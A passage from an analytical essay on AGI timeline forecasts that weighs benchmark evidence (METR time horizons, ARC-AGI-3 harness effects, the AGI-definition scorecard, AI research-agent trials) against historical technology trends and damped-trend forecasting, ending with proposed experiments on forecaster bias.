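A much more pessimistic forum post from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. That is more than 2,500 times the practice a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which comes to about 23 years. However, AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, while a language model already has a great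 deal of general knowledge when it starts a new game, as an adult does.

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of language models, think AGI will need a different kind of system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but won't be a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and one of the more informed sceptics, called the hype about coding agents "exaggerated" in October 2025 but was describing a phase shift by late January, according to *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026). He changed his view of the models' practical use, which doesn't mean he thinks they can now learn on the job.

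### An AGI score that includes a zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure the gap directly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The 33 co-authors, including Marcus, define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted the tests psychologists use for each, and made each ability worth ten points.

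| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points, didn't improve at all. Unless they do, the total can't exceed 77, even with full marks on the other seven abilities. This illustrates the sceptics' claim well, because somebody who extrapolated from the total would predict AGI in about two years without noticing that more than half of the missing points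 were in abilities that hadn't improved.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score doesn't mean much on its own. They chose to weight its components equally, and a model that scored 90 overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

It is less clear how much the zero on memory storage matters in practice. The storage tests include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and software can save such a list and add it to the model's prompt later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that using a model's short-term memory in place of long-term storage takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The reported time horizon of a working week is some evidence against this argument. But METR's tasks are self-contained and models finish them much faster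 than people do, so the tasks require far less memory than a week in an office.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems whose answers can't be scored automatically. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has shifted from what a model expects. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and rented processors for its experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

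The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours after small tests, and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. AI reviews had flagged many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

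These are failures of judgement, which a benchmark with a fixed score can easily miss. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. A similar setup with an older model had already built and released an iPhone app on its own, so the difficulty seems to be with open-ended research rather than long projects in general.

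Still, this study covers two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. Their agents predated GPT-6 Astra, and the team had no access to Anthropic's strongest model.

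The AI reviews also suggest how companies might overcome the weakness. If a model can reliably tell good research from bad, a company can use its verdicts to train other models to do better research. We don't yet know whether the AI reviewers can reliably tell the difference, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Programmers who already knew the project

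*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR study in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects where they had worked for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. METR started a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the same programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

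| Estimate | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Later study, returning programmers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Later study, new programmers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

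In the early result, having AI available slowed the programmers down, even though METR's time horizons, taken literally, implied that the best models could complete nearly half of the tasks alone. The tasks took two hours on average, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, though the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR's horizons compare models with people who are new to a project, whereas these programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code with very high standards. Patel says models can't acquire this sort of local knowledge.

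METR doesn't trust the later numbers. Some programmers refused to join the study because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of it for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI probably helps most, so METR thinks it likely underestimates the benefit. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from joining. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models meaningfully speed up programmers.

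The slowdown is strong evidence that benchmark gains don't necessarily carry over immediately. It had probably reversed within a year, so it does little to show that they never will. The programmers in the trial also believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%. That is a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity, including the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

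A model can also do well on a benchmark and still be of limited use because it is unreliable. In May 2026 the best model on METR's chart had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only 3.1 hours at 80%, a difference of about 2.4 doublings. In the earlier calculation, requiring 99% success added only a few years to the date, and even requiring 99.9% wouldn't delay it until 2050. If METR's curve kept its shape, models would complete year-long tasks that reliably in about 2032 with time horizons doubling every four months, or 2037 with doubling every seven months. METR has measured nothing close to 99.9%, so the gap between success rates could be wider than this.

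### Learning unfamiliar games

The non-profit ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI can learn in situations it hasn't seen before. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. Scores depend partly on how many actions a model uses compared with people, so blind trial and error earns little.

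When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to a revised version of the launch paper. Less than six months later, in early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. This rapid rise is the strongest evidence against the sceptics' claim, because the benchmark tests learning rather than stored skill.

News reports often gave Astra's score as 99.9%. Both scores are real, but ARC Prize obtained them with different harnesses, the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model selects what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the earlier part of a long game (compaction).

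OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much these features matter. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn.

| Model and games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and compaction |
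|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The comparison overstates the model's improvement because part of the gain came from better memory software. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard score of 62.7%, which is the right figure to compare with Sol's 7.8% when measuring progress between models.

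The higher score still shows that, within a single game, much of the model's apparent inability to learn came from software that made it forget. Letting a model remember its earlier moves is fair, since people remember theirs when they play.

Astra also learned from little experience. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more actions than people even after it could solve the games. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, the part of their reasoning test that involves inferring unstated rules from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 requires a very similar skill. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI needs thousands of times more experience than people to learn anything new.

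A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, in which case learning a new game would be one more skill that a company had built in. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. More importantly, a player doesn't need to remember anything after a game ends. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ou and Burnham of Epoch AI in which several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game 30 times. The models could write down lessons between games, but they didn't improve.

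Astra came out after that experiment, so it might do better. For now, models do seem able to learn in unfamiliar situations, but there is still good evidence that they don't turn experience into lasting skill. Anyone who forecasts a late date for AGI needs a reason to think this problem will take decades to solve.

### Whether a missing method would delay AGI

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if AGI does need a new method, this is no reason to put it far in the future. He lists the discoveries that led to current models, including modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the design behind language models) in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He then estimates the wait for another discovery of the same importance from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for when one knows nothing else, by which the median wait is as long as the time since the last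 one. The version he uses is

chance of waiting more than t years = a / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last such discovery. For the transformer, a was nine in 2026, so there is a 25% chance that the next discovery of that size takes no more than three years. Alexander stresses that even somebody who thinks AGI needs another deep learning should see a 25% chance of it within about five years. The same formula also gives the rest of the distribution:

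| AGI needs a discovery as big as | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2027 | 2028 | 2032 |
| The transformer (2017) | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

This is a good answer to people who say that AGI needs a new method and so isn't worth worrying about, but a much weaker one to someone who expects AGI in 2050. If AGI needs something as big as deep learning, Alexander's rule gives a median of 2042 for the discovery alone, and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2074. He thinks the true waits will be shorter, because AI has far more researchers now and AI itself will soon help them. He may be right, but then the conclusion depends on how much the extra researchers and AI will speed up the search, which we can't estimate from Lindy's Law.

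His second argument is that a new method wouldn't need years of scaling up. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale it up, but they now have the computing power. If language models stopped improving, he expects that the laboratories would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, and progress would resume from where it stopped.

The arrival of reasoning models supports this, since METR's doubling time shortened after 2024. But a trend can survive several changes of method and still end. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander himself describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. AI companies have plenty of reason to pay, so money is less likely to be the problem, but they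 could still fail to find a method that works.

The new method might also be incompatible with existing models. Readers of Astral Codex Ten brought up an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that a model trained to imitate people can't become a continual learner through later reinforcement learning. Companies would then have to train a new kind of system from scratch. With today's data centres, that might take months or a few years, but it wouldn't take decades. Byrnes thinks a much more powerful method may be waiting for someone to find it. In *Foom and Doom 1* he nevertheless concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that people could have made many years earlier. (Wheels on suitcases are one of his exceptions.)

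A more serious problem is that Alexander expects laboratories to search for new methods only when scaling stops working, because he thinks they won't take the risk while language models still turn extra computing power into better results. But the sceptics claim that benchmark results will keep improving while the ability to learn on the job doesn't. In that case scaling would never visibly fail, and laboratories would have less reason to look for what is missing. Customers might give them a reason, since an AI that learned a company's ways of working would be worth a lot to that company. Alexander's argument works well against sceptics who expect the measured trend to stall, but much less well against those who expect it to continue without producing AGI.

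AI might also find the new method itself. The commenter who defended *AI 2027* thinks that if agents do nearly all the coding and help interpret experiments, they could compress 5 to 15 years of research on continual learning into one to three. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover how learning works. But inventors don't need the ability they are trying to build, since people who couldn't fly built aeroplanes. A better reason for doubt is that the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested this summer abandoned promising ideas after a few hours.

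### When moving the goalposts is fair

Sceptics have often named an obstacle, seen AI overcome it, and then named another. Steve Newman, who later worked with Kirgis and colleagues, defended this in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), arguing that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Computer scientists once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, because every known chess player could think. Then chess programs succeeded by searching through possible moves. Makers of self-driving cars learned only after the cars had covered many miles that people would disable them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

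The chess example is a fair correction because we can explain how the program succeeded without general intelligence and name many other tasks it would fail. Newman's replacement was also specific. He said the tests that language models were passing required no context, no revision, and only a few minutes of work. Models have since completed much longer tasks, so task length is mostly no longer an obstacle. Patel and his critics still dispute whether models can handle context.

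Patel openly raises his standard for AI. He says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. Since it hasn't, he concludes that such work requires more than he realised. Many people blame slow adoption instead, but Patel replies that companies routinely hire skilled immigrants and quickly put them to work. He adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that companies would pay AI firms on that scale for a true substitute. Whether they do is a reasonable test of AI's ability to do real work, partly because nobody designed it with AI in mind.

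But Patel also expects to find in 2030 that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z", which he can't yet name. Allowing some time for unknown obstacles is sensible, and Lifland does so too. However, nobody can show that an unnamed obstacle has been overcome, so a forecast that depends on one is very hard to prove wrong. Revenue may also soon stop supporting Patel's view. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, and if that only tripled each year, it would reach about $270 billion by the end of 2027.

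Sceptics who redefine the obstacle after a model passes a test are evading the evidence if they would have counted a failure as evidence but don't count the success. Suppose that in March a sceptic gave AGI by 2032 a 20% chance. She thought there was an 80% chance that some model would score above 60% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months if AGI was that close, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. If every model had failed, she should have lowered her estimate to about 8%. Since one succeeded, she should raise it to 33%. She can still say that the benchmark leaves out continual learning and think AGI by 2032 unlikely. But if she leaves her estimate at 20%, she is treating the result as uninformative, and then she couldn't have used March's score of 0.50% as evidence for her view.

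ARC Prize passes this test. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it reported that its expectation about efficiency had been wrong. A harder version of the test now applies to the forum post that used AlphaStar as an example. Its author asked in November 2025 why all the text that language models had produced didn't contain one correct and novel idea in any academic field. That argument is very hard to make now, even if mathematicians reject some of this autumn's proofs. To keep the probability of AGI by 2032 below 1 in 1,000, the author would have to show that the post's other arguments were strong enough to support that estimate without this one.

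## How past technology trends continued or ended

Forecasters have had to decide whether to trust exponential trends in other technologies, and we now know how some of those trends turned out. Solar power kept growing long after official forecasters expected it to level off. Processor clock speeds stopped rising while the chip industry was still planning for at least another decade of growth. These cases show what good and bad reasons for doubt looked like at the time, though they can't settle whether AI's trend will last.

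### Solar power

Many governments rely on statistics and projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The solar projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook* are probably the best real-world example of the mistake the bias explanation describes.

| Edition | What the IEA projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 gigawatts installed in total by 2020 | 50 gigawatts installed in 2015 alone |
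| 2002–2010 | 1–5 gigawatts installed in 2015 | 50 gigawatts |
| 2018 | Yearly installations decline to 90 gigawatts by 2035 | About 135 gigawatts installed in one year, by 2021 |

Energy Bulletin gives the projection from 2000, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the one from 2018. The figures for 2015 come from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, which has an interest in making the IEA look bad.

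The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted successive editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) solar projections on one graph. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy* explains that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay about the same. Adding the same amount every year makes total capacity grow in a straight line. The one-third of Levy and Tasoff's sample with zero accuracy also extrapolated this way.

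Even the IEA's most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). This weakens the defence that the IEA's main scenario wasn't quite a forecast because it assumed governments would do only what they had already announced. Commercial forecasters also guessed too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the source for the 135 gigawatts, Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that yearly installations would peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024.

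Some forecasts were too low because forecasters overestimated an obstacle. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast of renewable installations in 2021 by nearly 40% within a year. The agency had expected Covid-19 to do lasting damage, but the disruption was mostly over within a few months. Such a reason is sensible once, but an agency that finds a new one every year for 15 years should question its method.

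Experts have also underestimated how quickly energy technologies get cheaper. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six technologies against costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others from simple models that extended past cost trends based on either time or the amount produced. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But even the models underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policy and market changes had transformed the energy sector.

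Extrapolation was more accurate than expert judgement here, though its forecasts were still too cautious. But all six technologies benefited from the same policies, so the result is closer to one success for extrapolation than to six.

Experts can revise their forecasts sharply when costs fall faster than they expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) finds that wind experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be about half what experts had predicted five years earlier. AGI forecasts have shifted similarly since 2022.

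### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through each second, and for decades raising it was one of the main ways to make computers faster. Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, a lecture given at the end of the boom, lists these figures:

| Year | Clock speed | Transistors per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.1 GHz | 1.2 million |
| 1997 | 0.4 GHz | 7.5 million |
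| 2001 | 2.0 GHz | 42 million |
| 2005 | 3.8 GHz | 1.7 billion |

By these figures, clock speed doubled every three years from 1991 to 1997 and about every 21 months from 1997 to 2001. Over the next four years it didn't quite double, and then it almost stopped rising. Lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis put the practical limit at around 4 GHz since 2006. Growth was fastest shortly before it ended. METR's doubling time has also shortened in recent years, but the history of clock speed is a reason not to infer from this that any limit is far away.

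The limit was heat. A chip's power use is roughly

power = α × C × F × V²

where α is the share of the time that its transistors are switching, C is their capacitance, F is the clock speed and V is the voltage. With each new generation, engineers shrank transistors to about 0.7 times their previous width. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and the clock could run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used 0.7 × 1.4 × 0.7², or about half as much power. Twice as many fitted into the same area, so the chip got faster without getting hotter.

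Dennard scaling stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. At a constant voltage, a smaller transistor uses about as much power as the larger one it replaces, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses about twice the power. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), it was difficult to go below about one volt, and the insulating layer in a transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Chips had meanwhile reached about 100 watts, which Horowitz (2014) describes as the most a cheap and reasonably quiet fan could cool.

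The chip industry partly foresaw the slowdown in clock speeds. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, his summer-school slides on the industry's 2001 roadmap, Kahng (2002) wrote that the "speed knob" and the "power knob" were both running out and that clock speed could not keep doubling with each generation. The roadmap, which had more than 800 contributors, therefore lengthened the doubling time from two years to about three, and then to about five after 2010. It still projected clock speeds of 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, when actual speeds were about a seventh of that.

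Had the old two-year doubling continued, chips would have reached about 300 GHz in 2016. The engineers had therefore named the obstacle and cut the naive forecast by a factor of ten, but they still overestimated. (The roadmap also set targets for suppliers, so its authors may not have believed every number.)

This is the best precedent for the bottleneck explanation. A sceptic in 2001 could point to a specific physical quantity, estimate when it would run out, and explain why shrinking the transistors, the usual response, wouldn't help.

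But after clock speeds stalled, designers put several processors on each chip, and total performance kept rising, as Horowitz describes. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) projected that the number of transistors on a high-performance chip would double every three years, from 1.1 billion in 2007 to 35 billion in 2022. The stall mattered most for programs that have to do one step after another, and much less for training neural networks, because many processors can share that work.

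A limit on training text might likewise end one kind of AI improvement while companies get further gains from another, as they did when they started training models to reason.

### Cultured meat

Optimistic forecasts about cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, have mostly failed. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions about when the technology would reach various milestones. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, 9 were right and 75 were wrong. Another 40 were due at the end of the year and looked likely to fail too.

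Most of these predictions came from cultured meat companies that need investors. The predictions weren't based on a long series of measurements, so their failure is weak evidence about whether trend extrapolation works. It gives more reason to distrust an AI company's promised date for AGI than to distrust METR's chart.

It is also hard to know how far to correct for hype. The research organisation Rethink Priorities later asked a panel of forecasters, who gave an 8% chance that a large discount chain would sell generic-brand cultured meat by the end of 2031, according to Faunalytics' *Will Cultured Meat Be Widely Available By 2050?*. Two outside evaluators thought the panel had been too pessimistic. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* summarises their complaints, including the small number of forecasters and an error in the units.

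### Extrapolating dozens of technologies

Three cases are too few to show how often exponential trends continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on many technologies. They point out that expert forecasts can suffer from herding or vested interests, and that for decades forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three.

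They started with cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They treat each one as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise is a random shock of typical size K. If costs followed a fixed trend line, they would return to it after a bad year. In a random walk, the next year's change starts from wherever the bad year left costs, so the shocks accumulate.

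To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average change over the last m years and extend it τ years ahead. Two things can go wrong. New shocks will push the cost off course, and the average over a few years may be a poor estimate of μ. The expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ comes from new shocks and the τ²/m from misjudging the trend. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the history behind it, misjudging the trend is the larger problem. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

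| Years ahead | Error with 5 years of data | Error with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.1 K |
| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 3.8 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 6.0 K |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five yearly changes before its starting date. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs.

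For forecasts of up to 11 years, progress showed no significant tendency to be slower or faster than the trend. Over longer periods, for which there was much less data, progress was slightly slower than predicted. A forecaster who assumed that each of these trends would soon weaken would therefore usually have done worse over a decade than one who extended them.

Basing forecasts on production instead of time wouldn't have avoided the big misses. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product companies have made. In the vast majority of cases, both are wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

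The same method can roughly estimate how likely AI progress is to fall far behind METR's trend by chance. Farmer and Lafond found that K is usually about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. If that held for AI, with seven years of data and a seven-month doubling time, there would be about a 5% chance that models still lacked a one-year time horizon in 2050, after allowing for runs of good and bad years. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, because AI's time horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

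The true chance is probably higher, because Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies to keep by looking at each one's whole history. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse might have failed their test, even though a forecaster during those ten years would have expected the improvement to continue. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, is among the 13 technologies they excluded.

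### How much to damp a trend

A forecaster who expects a trend to weaken, but can't say when, can build that into the forecast. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a widely used way to do this:

forecast(h) = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend

The level is the current value, the trend is the current change per step, and h is the number of steps ahead. The forecast is a straight line if φ is 1 and flat if φ is 0. If φ is 0.9, each step adds 90% as much as the one before, and the total change never exceeds nine times the current trend.

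Gardner and McKenzie applied the damped trend to ordinary values, but it also works on the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Without damping, a horizon that starts at 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every seven months would double about 1.7 times in the first year and 8.6 times in five years. If φ is 0.9 a year, each year's number of doublings is 90% of the previous year's, so the horizon doubles 1.5 times in the first year and 6.3 times in five years. It reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year, in early 2032 instead of June 2030.

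| φ per year | Date at a 4-month doubling time | Date at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 0.9 | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 0.85 | Mid-2029 | Early 2034 |
| 0.81 | Early 2030 | Late 2040 |
| 0.80 | Spring 2030 | Never |

At the seven-month rate, the damping parameter φ would have to be almost exactly 0.803 to give a date of 2050. With slightly more damping, the horizon levels off below 2,000 hours. Someone who is unsure how much to damp the trend should therefore mostly expect either an early date or a plateau that lasts until researchers find a new method. Their median might still be 2050, but only because it falls between those two possibilities.

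Damping has a good record in forecasting competitions. Gardner and McKenzie tested it on 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with a straight line, and the gap was wider for forecasts further ahead. Gardner later quoted a 2008 review that called damping "a benchmark forecasting method for all others to beat".

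The average combines different results for different kinds of series. In a subset of 111 series, the monthly and quarterly figures were erratic. The program damped their trends more than 70% of the time, which made the forecasts more accurate. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the program damped only about 20% of them, with no gain in accuracy. A rival system that damped every series did well on typical cases but made some extremely large errors, because its long-range forecasts were far too low for series that kept growing.

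So some damping can be sound practice. The reasonable amount depends on the forecaster's reference class, the set of past cases she treats as comparable. Monthly sales figures justify a lot of damping, and Farmer and Lafond's technologies justify almost none for the first decade. Forecasts of clock speed needed even more damping than the chip industry allowed for. METR's series looks most like the strongly trending yearly series, since its growth has sped up, and a program fitted to it would probably damp it very little. If LEAP's experts really expect the doubling time to rise from seven months to nearly three years soon after 2026, they are damping far more than the competition results would support and would need a specific obstacle to justify it.

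### Limits of the comparison

People remember solar power and processor clock speed because the forecasts were so wrong. Trends that continued roughly as expected get little attention, as do technologies that improved for five years and then faded before anyone had collected the data. Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies mainly by what data they could find, which also favours products that survived long enough for someone to keep records. Famous cases can show that forecasters sometimes underestimate a trend and sometimes expect it to last too long, but counting those cases doesn't tell us how likely either mistake is for AI.

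AI is also improving much faster than most technologies it would be compared with. Most of the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied took about seven years or longer to halve in cost, so even a 20-year forecast covered fewer than three halvings. Three doublings of METR's time horizon have been taking less than two years. The reported horizon grew about 4,800-fold between March 2022 and November 2026, while solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper over 57 years. If trends tend to end after a certain amount of growth rather than a certain number of years, the record of slow technologies makes AI's trend look more likely to continue than it is.

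The analogy with past technologies is weakest when forecasting whether AI can do real work. A watt of solar capacity was much the same product in 2013 as in 1980, so a lower price was clearly progress towards cheap solar power. Prices are harder to compare over time when the product itself changes, and Farmer and Lafond mention that television sets improved so much that they have this problem. Past technologies can help a forecaster judge whether time horizons will keep doubling, but not whether a model with a year-long horizon could learn an accountant's job.

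## Tests that could separate the two explanations

An expert could predict AGI in 2050 because they misjudge exponential growth or because they expect a bottleneck. The history of solar panels and processors is evidence about technology, not about forecasters, so researchers would have to test the experts themselves to tell which explanation applies.

Five tests could help tell the two explanations apart. Nobody appears to have run any of them in full on AGI dates, though the Forecasting Research Institute has tried similar methods on other AI questions.

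| Test | If late dates come from bias | If late dates come from bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show experts the same trend in different formats | Dates shift a lot | Dates hardly shift |
| 2. Measure exponential growth bias on unrelated problems | More biased experts give later dates | Bias and dates are unrelated |
| 3. Ask for dates if a named obstacle disappears | Dates hardly shift | Dates shift a lot |
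| 4. Ask for forecasts of the years in between | Growth is linear, or exponential but too slow | Growth bends in a particular year for a stated reason |
| 5. Record in advance what would count as overcoming the obstacle | Experts keep their dates when it happens | Experts revise by about as much as they said they would |

### Changing how the trend looks

A researcher could randomly divide AI experts into four groups and show all of them METR's time horizons since 2019. One group would read that the horizon grows by 228% a year, and another that it doubles every seven months. A third would see a linear chart, and a fourth would see a logarithmic one. Everyone would then give a median date for AGI, using the same definition. An expert who says 2050 because she expects a shortage of chips should say 2050 in any group.

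In an invented example, the median is 2050 among experts who see the linear chart and 2046 among those who see the logarithmic one, while extending the trend gives 2030. The format then accounts for

(2050 − 2046) / (2050 − 2030) = 4/20

or a fifth of the gap. This doesn't mean that bottlenecks account for the other four-fifths. In the chart experiment by Hutzler and colleagues, people still underestimated the fastest growth on logarithmic charts, so some bias would probably remain. But a fifth could also be too high, because some people overestimate growth when they see a logarithmic chart.

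Hutzler and colleagues explained both kinds of scale before they began, and an AGI version should do the same for every group, so that a misread axis isn't mistaken for a belief about AI. They showed everyone every format, but an AGI version should show each expert only one, because an expert who has just written 2050 under one chart will probably write it again under the next.

Dates could shift for reasons unrelated to compounding. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move AGI dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so a four-year shift is small by comparison. An expert might also take a steep chart as a hint about the answer the researcher wants. The researcher could check for these effects by giving a fifth group no chart and by varying something irrelevant, such as question order, to see how far that moves the dates.

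Finding no shift would also be hard to interpret. Most AI experts have seen METR's chart many times, usually on a logarithmic scale, so seeing it again may not change their dates. The sample may also be too small. Suppose experts' dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, and a panel of 339, the size of LEAP's in its first waves, is split into four groups of about 85. The margin of error on the difference between two groups' average dates would be about 4.5 years in either direction, so the test would probably miss a four-year shift. Testing only two formats, with about 170 experts in each group, would be better because it would reduce the margin to 3.2 years.

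### Measuring the bias directly

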